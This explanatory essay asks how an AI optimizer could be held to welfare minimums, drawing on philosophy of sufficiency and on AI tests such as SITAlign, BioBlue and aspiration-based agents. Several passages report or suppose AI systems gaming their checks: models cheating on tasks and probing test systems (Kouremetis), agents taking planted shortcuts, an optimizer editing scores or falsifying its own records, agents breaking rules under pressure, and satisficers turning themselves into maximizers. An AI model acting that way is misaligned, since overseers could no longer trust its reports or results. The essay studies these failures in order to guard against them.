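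Someone also has to audit the records. Lines, in a commentary on a study of gaming in four New Zealand emergency departments, considers whether performance statistics are reliable without independent verification. When auditors spot-checked 41 English NHS trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three, so honest mistakes may be the more common problem. With an AI system, the auditor should collect some data separately, because a system that keeps its own records can make them consistent with each other even when they are wrong.

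Unannounced checks are the natural way to prevent timing tricks. If the optimizer knows which week the inspector will choose, it needs to provide friendship only in that one week of the year. If the inspector picks a week at random, and the optimizer must have at least a 95% chance of passing, it can skip no more than two weeks a year. If the inspector picks four weeks independently, the optimizer can't skip any and still have the same 95% chance. Bevan and Hood recommend this kind of uncertainty for hospitals, and compare it to speed cameras when drivers know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

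They also favor in-person visits, partly because staff talk to inspectors. They note that inspection teams in American and Australian nursing homes almost always get a useful tip from someone who works there. If an AI system ran a service without human staff, inspectors would lose that source of information, so the people whom the minimums protect would need their own way to reach an inspector. But random visits do little about a fake that runs all year, such as the automated messages.

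Designers can run another kind of surprise check on AI systems. Efroni builds shortcuts into ordinary tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. A designer could do the same with a welfare minimum, for example by leaving an obvious way to edit the friendship scores and watching whether the optimizer uses it. A system that recognizes the trap may avoid it and cheat elsewhere, so passing the check is weaker evidence of honesty than failing it is of cheating.

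The remaining option is to constrain how the optimizer may reach each level, most simply by listing forbidden methods. Kouremetis tried this with the 22 models, first telling them to solve the problems legitimately, then listing prohibited behaviors and warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more after a warning. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test.

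These were instructions, which a model can disregard. A hard constraint would be stronger, but it would still block only the forbidden methods it lists. The designer could instead list what the optimizer may do, such as paying for transport or opening a social club, and forbid everything else. This excludes both tricks and good ideas that nobody has thought of, but the loss seems worth accepting where the measure is poor. The designer can also add newcomers to the register automatically and extend the earlier rule for deaths, so that anyone who drops off the register also counts as having nothing.

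The rule against changing people is the hardest of these to write, because almost anything that helps a lonely person also changes how she sees her life. The rule could require the optimizer to explain in advance what it intends to do and what effect it expects, and to go ahead only if she agrees. A shy man might well agree to therapy that would make company easier for him, but he would be much less likely to agree to a program designed to stop him from noticing that he has none.

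## What have tests of AI systems with several minimum targets found?

Researchers have tested AI systems that must hold several quantities at or near set levels. As stand-ins for human welfare goods such as health and friendship, the tests used scores from automated judges, the needs of a simulated body, or penalties in a maze. They give some evidence on the narrower question of whether a system can follow a rule with several targets at all.

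### Helpfulness above a floor of harmlessness

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that makes a language model's responses as helpful as possible while keeping another quality, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. Reward models, which are AI systems trained to score responses, measure both qualities. SITAlign steers the language model as it writes, without retraining it. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, SITAlign takes the ten most likely next tokens and estimates how the finished response would score on both qualities if the model chose each one. It then shifts the odds toward tokens with a high weighted sum of the two estimates. The weight on harmlessness is a Lagrange multiplier, which SITAlign recalculates for every token.

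To find a threshold, the researchers had a small model, Zephyr-7B, write 20 responses to each of a set of test prompts. A reward model scored the harmlessness of each response from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether it was harmless. Among responses that scored at least −12, GPT-4 judged over 90% to be harmless. They conclude that setting a threshold is not particularly hard for a given reward model. That may be right where GPT-4 is an acceptable judge, but nobody has a comparable judge of how much friendship is enough. Even if SITAlign applies the threshold perfectly, up to a tenth of the responses above it may be harmful.

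The main experiments compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards and has no threshold. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the method did at least as well as the baseline. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness beat the other method's by 22.3% with a threshold on harmlessness and by about 10% with a threshold on humor. SITAlign also did better in a third experiment, which maximized the quality of summaries with a threshold on their faithfulness to the original text.

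However, the rival did better on the qualities that had thresholds. SITAlign became more helpful partly by giving up harmlessness above the minimum, as an optimizer with a binding constraint should. Whether this was a good trade depends on the threshold. The researchers required a win-tie rate of only 50% for harmlessness, so SITAlign could do worse than the baseline on half the prompts. When they raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly and then leveled off, while helpfulness fell.

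SITAlign's constraint also applies to an average, so it allows the "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues found in training, where very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. The paper's theorems don't rule this out, because they limit SITAlign's loss on a combined score, in which extra helpfulness can offset missing harmlessness, and don't limit a shortfall in harmlessness itself. GPT-4 also helped choose the threshold and then judged the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both.

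Each of the three experiments had only one threshold. SITAlign's formula allows any number, but the results can't show what it would do if two thresholds conflicted.

The paper leaves open whether thresholds would also help with overoptimization, where a system pushes a reward score so high that real quality falls. An older experiment suggests they can, if they work as caps. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Ted Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small dialogue model on two reward scores at once. Each score was a useful guide up to a point, beyond which raising it made the replies worse by other measures. They used constraints to hold each score near that point, and the replies improved. They also found that the right cap for each score depended on how closely the two were correlated, so a designer can't safely find the caps one at a time.

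A cap like this limits how much an optimizer can gain from a bad measure, but it doesn't improve the measure, as the earlier example of automated messages showed. Choosing the cap also requires a better measure of quality, to determine where the score stops being useful.

### Two needs at once

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can hold quantities steady over a long run of decisions. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini 10 trials each on every task, with 100 steps per trial. After each step, they told the model the new levels and the reward for its last action.

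| Task | What the model decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One need | How much to consume to keep a bodily need near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | The same, for two needs that don't affect each other | Both often drove one need far above its target, and sometimes neglected one |
| Two stocks | How to split up to 10 units a step between two stocks, with less reward per unit as a stock grows | Both often put everything into one stock, less often after a hint to balance them |
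| Renewable food | How much to harvest from a supply that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

In the task with two needs, each need had a target of 100, and random changes pushed it up or down. The model could add to a need but not subtract from it, so when a need was too high, the right choice was to wait. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had let the second need drift about 300 units too high by step 30. It then began adding larger amounts at almost every step, first 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, and the need finished 10,978 units above its target.

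The first need stayed within about 10 units of its target in the published steps of that trial. Neither need was far below its target, so a rule that set only minimums would have penalized little. BioBlue also penalizes excess, which suits needs such as food and warmth but is stricter than a minimum. The trial is still a bad sign for a system with minimums. Resources in this task were unlimited, but with a fixed budget, the units that went into the second need would have had to come from something else.

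The task with two stocks did have a limited budget. In one trial without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its 10 units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all of them into the first stock. It finished with 1,076 units of the first stock and 154 of the second. In a trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini did much the same but chose the second stock, finishing with 125 units of the first and 1,105 of the second.

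Pihlakas and Kuriakose deliberately report no overall scores, so finding the failure rate for any task requires going back to their published raw data. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, explains that averaging would hide the failures. For example, the two trials above average about 600 units of the first stock and 630 of the second, which looks almost perfectly balanced.

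That is a good reason not to average the stocks, but it doesn't justify leaving out how many trials failed. "Frequently" could mean four out of ten trials or nine out of ten. With so few trials, even an exact count would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If five out of ten failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

The failures don't seem to come from the difficulty of the task. A program that adds only what each need is missing would keep both needs close to their targets. The models also managed to wait when they had only one need to look after. The prompt included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", which might encourage maximizing, but the single-need prompt contained the same words. Many trials began well, and some stayed that way until the end. Pihlakas and colleagues report that once a model went wrong, it usually didn't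 recover.

The latest version of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. This would explain why the problems start late and then persist, but not why the models handle a single need so much more easily. The paper calls that an open question. Another proposed explanation is that developers train models on a weighted sum of several rewards. With equal weights, giving 10 units to one stock is as good as giving 5 to each of two, so training may never have taught the models to balance. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

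Hiding the history would directly test the copying explanation. The current levels contain everything a model needs to choose well, so a model that copies its past actions should do better when it can't see them. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, planned to try this, along with regularly reminding models of the instructions and automatically measuring how often and how early each one goes wrong.

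Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so their failures are weak evidence of how often the best current systems would fail. Nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models. The closest recent work, *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), tested eight language models as agents in simulated economic settings. The models broke safety rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of 828 test cases. In longer tests of 30 periods, some agents that complied at first began to break the rules as the pressure to perform increased. The failures in BioBlue also started late, but the cause may differ, since breaking a rule can help an agent reach its goal, while adding food when the level is already 10,000 units too high does not.

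### Learning a ranked list of thresholds

BioBlue tested models that others had already trained. Tercan and Prabhu studied systems that must learn the rule from scratch, with thresholds ranked by importance. In their maze, described earlier, the usual learning method either ignores the bad tiles or gives the system no reason to reach the exit.

Earlier researchers had tested the same method without noticing this problem. In one of their tests, the main objective was to find treasure and the second was to finish quickly. Finishing quickly already requires heading for an end point, so the second objective made up for the flaw in how the method handled the first. Tercan and Prabhu exposed the flaw by choosing a second objective that a system can satisfy by standing still. Tests of minimums could be misleading in the same way. An optimizer might keep people healthy only because its other goal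 depends on healthy workers, and the health minimum would appear to work until that goal changed.

Tercan and Prabhu's own method improves the most important objective until it reaches its threshold, then moves to the next one. From then on, it accepts only changes that should not lower the objectives already at their thresholds. A change that looks neutral can still lower an earlier objective slightly, just as someone who walks straight ahead across the side of a rounded hill ends up slightly lower. The method therefore has a caution setting that requires each change to point somewhat uphill for the earlier objectives too.

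The new method did better than the old one but was still unreliable. When avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a system that succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts. When reaching the exit came first and avoiding bad tiles second, only 4 of 10 runs did, after 4,000 practice attempts each. In a third test, the system had to find the fruit with the right mix of six nutrients on a branching tree with 32 fruits. The old method failed, and the new one succeeded only with a suitable setting for caution.

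Tercan and Prabhu used a very basic learning algorithm and expect more stable algorithms to do better. A designer could also train ten systems and keep the four that work, since it is easy to see whether a system has reached the exit of a maze. It would be much harder to tell whether a system had met a minimum for friendship or autonomy.

### Seven dimensions of flourishing

The tests so far used scores and simulated needs that have little to do with a person's life as a whole. The Flourishing AI Benchmark comes closer, but it tests the advice that language models give, not the decisions of an optimizer. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes the benchmark's 1,229 questions, which cover seven dimensions from a measure developed by Harvard's Human Flourishing Program: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct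 answer, and AI judges score the responses to the others. The judges also score a response on any other dimension they rate as relevant, so advice about money can lose points for its effect on character.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which is the seventh root of their product. This penalizes imbalance more than an ordinary average does, but it doesn't set a minimum for each dimension. The benchmark's pass mark is 90 out of 100, so a model that scored 100 on six dimensions would pass with 48 on the seventh. With an ordinary average, it would pass with 30. If each dimension had its own pass mark of 90, the model would fail in both cases.

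No model passed the benchmark when it came out in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72, according to *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*, the announcement by Gloo, the technology company behind the project. Average scores ranged from 81 for finances to 35 for faith, with 72 for health and 56 for meaning. A model with the average score on every dimension would get about 60 overall, or 66 if the benchmark left out faith.

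Later accounts don't match these figures. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) reports that the original 28 models scored between the high 40s and the high 80s, which is incompatible with a top score of 72 unless someone rescored them. The higher scores of 2026 therefore may not reflect progress. Comparing the same models over time is more informative, and Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) does this for the five that were still available six months after its first report. It also gives their scores on a second version of the benchmark, which evaluates answers from a Christian point of view.

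| Model | General, December 2025 | General, June 2026 | Christian, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 79 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78 | 78 | 62 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 84 | 84 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83 | 79 | 64 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83 | 79 | 65 |

Changing the definition of a good life lowers every model's score by 14 to 18 points, while the best and worst models on the general version are only 6 points apart. The judges' definition of flourishing therefore affects scores more than the choice among these models does. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* reports that none of 36 models scored above 78 on the Christian version in June 2026, and that faith was again the weakest dimension, averaging 50. Gloo attributes this to models defaulting to secular, neutral answers. A Christian user may well see that as a failing, but an atheist could reasonably prefer a model that scores low.

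A more basic limit of the benchmark as a test of minimums is that each model gives a single answer to each question, and the judges score only the text. Nobody follows the advice, so a high score for relationships doesn't show that anyone's relationships improved. A single answer also can't reveal the kind of failure that appeared in BioBlue only after dozens of steps.

### Counting clean runs

These tests differ too much to combine their numbers, but they all show that a system can do well overall while failing badly on one target. The remedy is to count the runs in which the system met every target at every step. Showing that failures are rare then takes many runs. If a system completes ten runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a designer would need about 300 runs without a failure.

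Tests also have to run for as long as the task the system will do. In one BioBlue trial, GPT-4o mini kept both needs close to their targets for 41 steps before it started to increase one without limit, so a 40-step test would have recorded a success.

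## What should be pursued once every threshold is met?

Widerquist remarks that a minimum is appealing partly because it seems to give a society an important but achievable duty, after which people can pursue other goals without worrying about the inequalities that remain. He doubts that a society would ever have enough resources to fulfill that duty. A powerful enough optimizer might meet every threshold, though, and the thresholds wouldn't determine what it did next.

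In the first worked example, outcomes B and C both meet all four minimums of 50. B has a surplus of 10 units on each good, while C's whole surplus is 70 units of pleasure.

| Rule for choosing | B | C | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 240 | 270 | C |
| Largest smallest surplus | 10 | 0 | B |
| Largest sum of the square roots of the surpluses | 12.6 | 8.4 | B |
| Largest sum of the square roots of the levels | 31.0 | 32.2 | C |
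| Largest product of the levels | 12.96 million | 15 million | C |

The last three rules all favor balance to some degree, but two of them still select C. The two square-root rules differ only in where the count starts. Raising friendship from 50 to 60 adds 0.7 points if the count starts at zero, and 3.2 points if it starts at the threshold. Starting at the threshold makes the first unit above it extremely valuable, which is odd, because the person already has enough.

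### The view that nothing more is owed

Someone who accepts the negative thesis can answer that the choice doesn't matter, because people who have enough have no further claims. Nielsen's umbel view is completely indifferent to inequalities if and only if nobody is below any relevant threshold. No country meets that condition today, so the indifference has no practical effect yet. But if an optimizer met it, the indifference would apply to everything it did from then on.

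Paula Casal's best-known objection to the negative thesis concerns a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It receives a donation of luxuries, including delicious meals, rooms for visitors and the best films, and the administrators arbitrarily give them all to a few patients. This seems unfair, though nobody falls below a threshold. The negative thesis also doesn't support Casal's views that the richest people should give the most after a disaster such as a tsunami, and that progressive taxes are better than regressive ones even if either would leave everyone with enough.

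A defender of separate thresholds could reply that blatant favoritism might push the neglected patients below the threshold for social status, and the indifference would then no longer apply. But if those patients never found out about the luxuries, their status might be unaffected, and the administrators' choice would still seem unfair.

Frankfurt himself wrote that having enough means meeting a standard, not reaching a limit (quoted in Shields 2012, *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*). People with enough can therefore still benefit from more. Casal's objection is strongest when the thresholds are low, because the neglected patients then have much to gain.

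### Do people with enough have claims at all?

Axelsen and Shields (2025), in *How Thresholds Matter*, argue that Casal's examples miss their target if thresholds mark which claims count at all. They distinguish the bounds of justice, which exclude some claims completely, from its demands, which settle conflicts among the claims that remain. Nobody can demand a fiancé or a new best friend from the state, for example, however much she would benefit. (A minimum on friendship is compatible with this if it covers only the opportunity to make friends.)

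Debates about global justice work the same way. Some philosophers think that only fellow citizens can make claims of justice on one another. A critic can't refute them by pointing out that a starving foreigner needs help more than a poor compatriot does, because they deny that need creates a claim of justice across borders. The critic has to attack their reason for excluding foreigners. Likewise, if patients with enough have no claims of justice, comparing how much each of them would enjoy the films is irrelevant.

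The exclusion still needs a reason. One possible reason is that the goods are satiable, so having more than enough adds no value. After a disaster that caused vitamin K deficiencies, for example, it wouldn't matter which well-supplied people gave up their spare supplements, so Casal's point about the tsunami would not apply. But Axelsen and Shields point out that more resources can improve people's health and security even at high levels. And where more of a good has no further value, favoring the worse off leads to the same conclusion without any threshold.

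They find it more promising to say that justice can be complete even if the goods can't. On this view, a person who is free from duress could still become healthier, but nobody owes her that as a matter of justice. One attraction of the view is that people could, in principle, fulfil all their duties of justice. A critic can ask why justice should be only about freedom from duress. Axelsen and Shields reply that every theory of justice faces a question like this, which is true but gives no particular support to thresholds.

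Their remaining suggestion is to define "justice" narrowly for practical reasons, so that complaints from the rich don't weaken the word when it is used to criticize poverty. They concede that this argument can't stand alone. It also depends on many people having too little, which is no longer true once everyone has met every threshold.

The distinction between excluding a claim and giving it zero weight matters less for designing an optimizer than for philosophy. Axelsen and Shields grant that both lead to the same choices, though they think only exclusion explains why the claim doesn't count. However, if the threshold marks only the point where claims of justice end, other reasons can still apply above it. The hospital administrators might not owe anyone a film but still have good reason to be generous. A designer could accept the negative thesis about justice and still give the optimizer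 a goal based on kindness.

### A different principle above the threshold

Crisp thinks special concern for the worse off disappears at the threshold, but benefits above it still count. In the full version of his wine example, the threshold is 25 units of well-being, and everyone is far above it. A benefactor can give wine to 10 rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people, and each recipient gains two units. If the rich people's lower position gives them no priority, the benefactor can choose the super-rich because their total benefit is greater. An optimizer that applied the same principle to goods would choose C.

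Liam Shields proposes a less specific change, which he calls a shift. In one version of the earlier example of his view, the weight given to helping someone fell by one point per unit up to the threshold and then stayed constant. The weight doesn't have to jump at the threshold, but the rate at which it falls changes abruptly there. Philosophers who favor the worse off without a threshold usually expect that rate to change smoothly.

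Timmer (2021) describes sufficientarians as combining the positive thesis with either the negative thesis or the shift. The negative thesis can be seen as the extreme shift, in which distribution stops mattering above the threshold. Shields (2017) instead defends principles on which distribution still matters in itself above the threshold. But Vandamme (2017), in *Why not More Equality?*, points out that Shields doesn't choose between equality, priority for the worse off and other candidates. A designer who accepts the shift therefore knows that the optimizer's rule should change at 50, but still has to decide which rule to use above it.

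Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, give a complete rule, partly to formalize Crisp's view. It ranks outcomes in two steps:

1. Prefer the outcome with the larger sum, over everyone below θ, of *g*(*u*ᵢ) − δ.
2. If those sums are equal, prefer the outcome with the larger sum, over everyone at or above θ, of *g*(*u*ᵢ) − *g*(α).

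*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s lifetime well-being and θ is the threshold. The function *g* converts well-being into value. Below the threshold, each extra unit of well-being adds less value than the one before. Above it, extra units may add less and less or all add the same amount. The constant δ is at least as high as any value *g* takes below the threshold, so each person below the threshold lowers the first sum. α is the critical level, which means that adding a person whose well-being is exactly α makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

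If everyone has enough and the population is fixed, the rule's ranking of outcomes depends only on the shape of *g*. Suppose the threshold is 50 and there are two people, who have 50 and 92 in one outcome and 70 each in another. If *g* is a straight line above the threshold, the first outcome ranks higher, by 142 to 140, as it would for Crisp. If *g* is the square root, the second ranks higher, by 16.73 to 16.66. The designer therefore still has to choose the shape of *g*, since the rule allows a range of answers.

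The critical level matters when an optimizer can affect how many people exist. Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical level can't be below the threshold if people below the threshold have absolute priority and making someone better off at nobody's expense is always an improvement. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the critical level is 40. Adding a person at 45 would count as an improvement among those below the threshold, so three people at 40, 45 and 50 would rank above three people at 40, 1,000 and 1,000, even though the second outcome is better for two of them and worse for nobody.

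Setting the critical level at 60 would stop an optimizer from improving its score by creating millions of people at 55, because each would subtract from the second sum. If the critical level is above the point at which a life is worth living, the rule also avoids what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. The rule can also avoid the sadistic conclusion, that adding a few miserable people is sometimes better than adding many people whose lives are worth living, but only if "enough" means a life just barely worth living. With any higher threshold, each person below it lowers the first sum even if their life is worth living, and enough such people lower it more than one miserable person does. Anyone who wants ambitious minimums on health and friendship therefore has to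 accept the sadistic conclusion or use a different rule for population.

The formula also measures each person's well-being with a single number, so it can't rank B and C until somebody decides how much well-being 70 extra units of pleasure provide compared with 10 extra units of every good. Separate minimums made such an exchange rate unnecessary below the thresholds, but most rules for the surplus need one.

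### Higher thresholds and upper limits

Once everyone has met the thresholds, a designer could raise them. If they all rose from 50 to 60, C would become unacceptable and B would pass, but the same problem would arise at 60. Hickey describes Robert Huseby's suggestion that the negative thesis should refer to a second, much higher threshold. Indifference between people who are all extremely well off is easier to accept than indifference between a billionaire and someone just above the minimum. However, everyone below the higher threshold would have absolute priority over everyone above it, so Widerquist's objection about unlimited sacrifices would apply there.

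The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns instead proposes upper limits, a view called limitarianism, on which it is wrong for anyone to have too much. Hickey argues that sufficientarians have good reasons to accept this. It lets them say that the gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 is unimportant but the gap between $15,000, just above the minimum, and $1 million matters. Limitarianism also helps explain who should pay for the minimums, which is one answer to Casal's point about donations after a tsunami.

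Hickey notes, though, that Robeyns meant limitarianism for a world in which many people don't have enough. Part of the case for taking a rich person's surplus is that it could meet somebody's urgent need, and that reason no longer applies when nobody has one. Extreme wealth can still buy political influence, but if political equality is on the list of minimums, that problem would already count as a shortfall.

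A weaker limit follows from the minimums. In Hickey's example, 10 people share 30 units, and each is entitled to 2. Nobody can then have more than 12, because the other nine need 18. A hard constraint already implies this limit, so stating it separately adds nothing. The limit still allows the optimizer to give one person 12 units and everyone else 2.

An explicit upper limit can rule out more. If the designer allowed at most 100 units of any good, C would fail because it has 120 units of pleasure. But if the extra 20 units harmed nobody, the limit would only make the person who lost them worse off. Upper limits therefore suit money and power better than pleasure or health, because one person's excess money or power can harm others.

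### Letting people choose

The designer could also let people decide what to do with their own surplus. This is probably the best answer when one person is choosing between B and C, for the same reason that the painter was entitled to neglect her friends for her art. The optimizer would offer the person both outcomes and carry out their choice. Its descriptions of the outcomes would still have some influence on that choice, so the designer should also restrict its methods of persuasion.

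When there are several people, someone must first divide the surplus among them. Suppose three people all have enough and 300 units of resources remain. Giving each person 100 units to spend as she likes uses equality to decide the distribution. If they vote instead, two of them can take 150 units each and leave the third with nothing extra. The majority then has the same role as the administrators in Casal's hospital example. The designer could require unanimity, but then any one of them could block every proposal.

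*My lab's small AI safety agenda* (Heitzig, updated 2024) proposes six informal rules for AI systems, one of which is that a system should do what the people its behavior affects would collectively decide. Three rules take priority over this one: never optimize, don't cause harm, and prevent other agents from breaking either of those rules. This has the same structure as putting minimums first and letting people choose above them. Heitzig's research group planned to study which voting methods would produce fair and inclusive decisions. That work might improve the vote over the 300 units, but people would still need to decide what the majority may not take.

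### What an indifferent optimizer does

Unlike a person who stops caring how a surplus is distributed, an optimizer that has met all its minimums may have no other reasons to guide it, but it still acts. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the order of its search determines how everyone lives above the thresholds. If it breaks ties by choosing the plan that uses the least electricity, saving electricity becomes its main goal.

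The tie-breaking rule matters more as resources grow. In the earlier budget example, a unit of resource bought 2 units of pleasure or 1 of any other good, so the four minimums cost 175 of the 300 units. That left 125 units, or 42% of the budget. With 3,000 units, the same minimums would leave 94%. A very powerful optimizer would therefore use almost all its resources on whatever goal it pursued above the minimums.

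Telling the optimizer to do nothing further once every threshold is met doesn't solve the problem either, because, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it is 99% sure that everyone has enough, and each round of checking removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. One round raises its confidence to 99.9% and another to 99.99%. If its only goal is to make success as probable as possible, another round is always worth doing, however many resources it uses.

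A penalty for using resources would stop this. If success is worth 1,000 points and each round of checking carries a one-point penalty, the first round gains 9 points before the penalty and the second gains only 0.9, which is less than the penalty, so the optimizer stops after one round. But if the minimums have absolute priority, no penalty can outweigh the gain in certainty, so Widerquist's problem returns even if nobody is short of anything.

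An optimizer that only has to be 99% sure can stop once it reaches that level. Computer scientists call this kind of agent a satisficer, because it accepts any option that reaches a set level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose target is an expected nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has met its target, while an agent trying to maximize its certainty would keep recounting them.

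Armstrong mainly argues that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers. A satisficer that can rewrite itself can usually reach its target by becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer does at least as well on average. A commenter on the post adds a case in which becoming a maximizer is the only way to reach the target. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximizer, she would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

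This doesn't show that every satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer, since one whose current plan reaches the target has no reason to change. The danger is that the target rules out so little that the satisficer also has no reason not to change, unless the designer gives it one.

Having several targets helps somewhat. Another commenter objected that an agent maximizing one quantity could ruin its chances of having enough of the others. Armstrong replied that the agent could combine its targets into one by using the smallest surplus. The combined target isn't quite equivalent to the separate ones. Suppose two goods are equally likely to have surpluses of 10 and −5 or of −5 and 10, respectively. Each good's average surplus is 2.5, but the smallest surplus is always −5. An agent that maximized the smallest surplus would not neglect any good on its list, so it would not favor the electrode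 case. But it could still use every available resource to raise that surplus, and it might neglect anything the designer had left off the list.

### Aiming for a range

Heitzig proposes designing agents that don't maximize at all. He requires the probability of success to be well below 100%, to avoid "fulfilling the aspiration becoming an optimization problem through the backdoor". This conflicts with the wish to guarantee that everyone has enough. If each person in a country of a million has a 99% chance of having enough, 10,000 people will fall short on average. A stricter requirement protects more people but leaves the optimizer less freedom to stop optimizing.

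In the comments on Heitzig's agenda, one critic argues that any agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing something. Heitzig replies that one can always invent a function that an agent's behavior happens to maximize, but this doesn't mean the agent chose its behavior by searching for the maximum. This seems right, and the search for the maximum is what leads to endless recounting. Another critic says that any highly capable agent with the wrong goals is dangerous, whether or not it maximizes. Heitzig agrees that giving up maximization isn't enough for safety, but considers it necessary.

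He and three colleagues have worked out an algorithm for such an agent in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). The agent has an aspiration set, the range of outcomes it should accept, instead of a quantity to maximize. Their example is buying ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most €1 each. The set applies to expected totals and must be convex, so that mixtures of acceptable results are also acceptable.

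In a made-up example with one good, the agent must keep a patient's expected health between 50 and 70 and has three treatments to choose from. Each treatment allows a different range of expected health, and the agent's later actions determine the value within that range.

| Treatment | Expected health it leaves open | What the agent aims for after choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
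| Moderate | 30 to 90 | 50 to 70 |
| Intensive | 60 to 100 | 60 to 80 |

1. Before starting, the agent calculates these ranges by working backward from the end of the task. With one good, it needs two complete plans, one giving the lowest expected health and one the highest. With two goods it needs three plans, whose results form the corners of a triangle, and with four goods it needs five. It can reach any point between the corners by choosing among the plans at random.
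2. It picks one treatment freely, by any method the designer likes. It also picks alternatives that could correct the result if the first choice pulls it too far in one direction.
3. It moves the original target of 50 to 70 just far enough to fit within each treatment's range, and shrinks it if necessary. This gives the last column of the table.
4. It sets the probability of its free choice as high as the target allows. If it picked the moderate treatment, it can use it for certain. If it picked the mild one, it uses mild and intensive treatment with equal probability, because the average of 40 to 60 and 60 to 80 is 50 to 70.
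5. It carries out the treatment, sees what happens, sets a new target for the new situation and repeats the process.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total always ends up in the aspiration set if it can get there at all. The calculations stay manageable as the number of goods grows. The researchers couldn't prove how long the search for suitable plans takes, but if the plans' results were scattered evenly in all directions, the search would take nine attempts on average for four goods.

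In the second step, the agent is free to consider other concerns. It can favor actions that make the result less variable, or that resemble what people usually do in the same situation. It can also avoid positions from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings, deliberately or through a fault. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these safety measures, since that could bring back the original problem. Their agent chooses partly at random but is more likely to pick safer actions. They reason that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

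However, a limit on expected health is a poor substitute for a minimum. Suppose the agent uses the intensive treatment and aims for expected health of 60 to 80. If the treatment goes well, later care can bring the patient to between 80 and 100, and if it goes badly, to between 40 and 100. With equal chances of each, the algorithm's new target is 80 to 90 if the treatment goes well and 45 to 65 if it goes badly. An unlucky patient could therefore end up at 45 even though the agent could have brought her to 100, because better results for lucky patients keep the average within the original target.

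The designer could instead have the algorithm require at least a 99% chance that the patient's final health is 50 or more, with a similar condition for each other good. That comes much closer to a minimum. An agent with such a target starts out as a satisficer, but its targets can shrink over time, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

The proof assumes that the agent can see what situation it is in and knows the probability of every result of every action. It also assumes that the task has a finite number of situations and that the agent never returns to one it has left. These assumptions fit a short, well-understood task better than running a health ministry. Dima and colleagues report promising early experiments in which an agent learned the necessary estimates for a single quantity. The guarantee no longer holds if those estimates are wrong.

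The algorithm also doesn't forbid the agent to build a maximizer. If the target has an upper end, a maximizer would probably overshoot it, which makes building one less useful. But the agent could still sometimes build one and balance that with another action that undershoots. The safety measures make this less likely, provided they detect that a maximizer is dangerous.

The designer also has to choose an upper limit for the aspiration set. If every good must be between 50 and 70, B is acceptable and C isn't. If the upper limit is 150, both are acceptable, and the agent may choose between them at random. Dima and colleagues leave the limits to the user, so anyone who wants the agent to choose B needs a reason to set the upper limit at 70 rather than 150.
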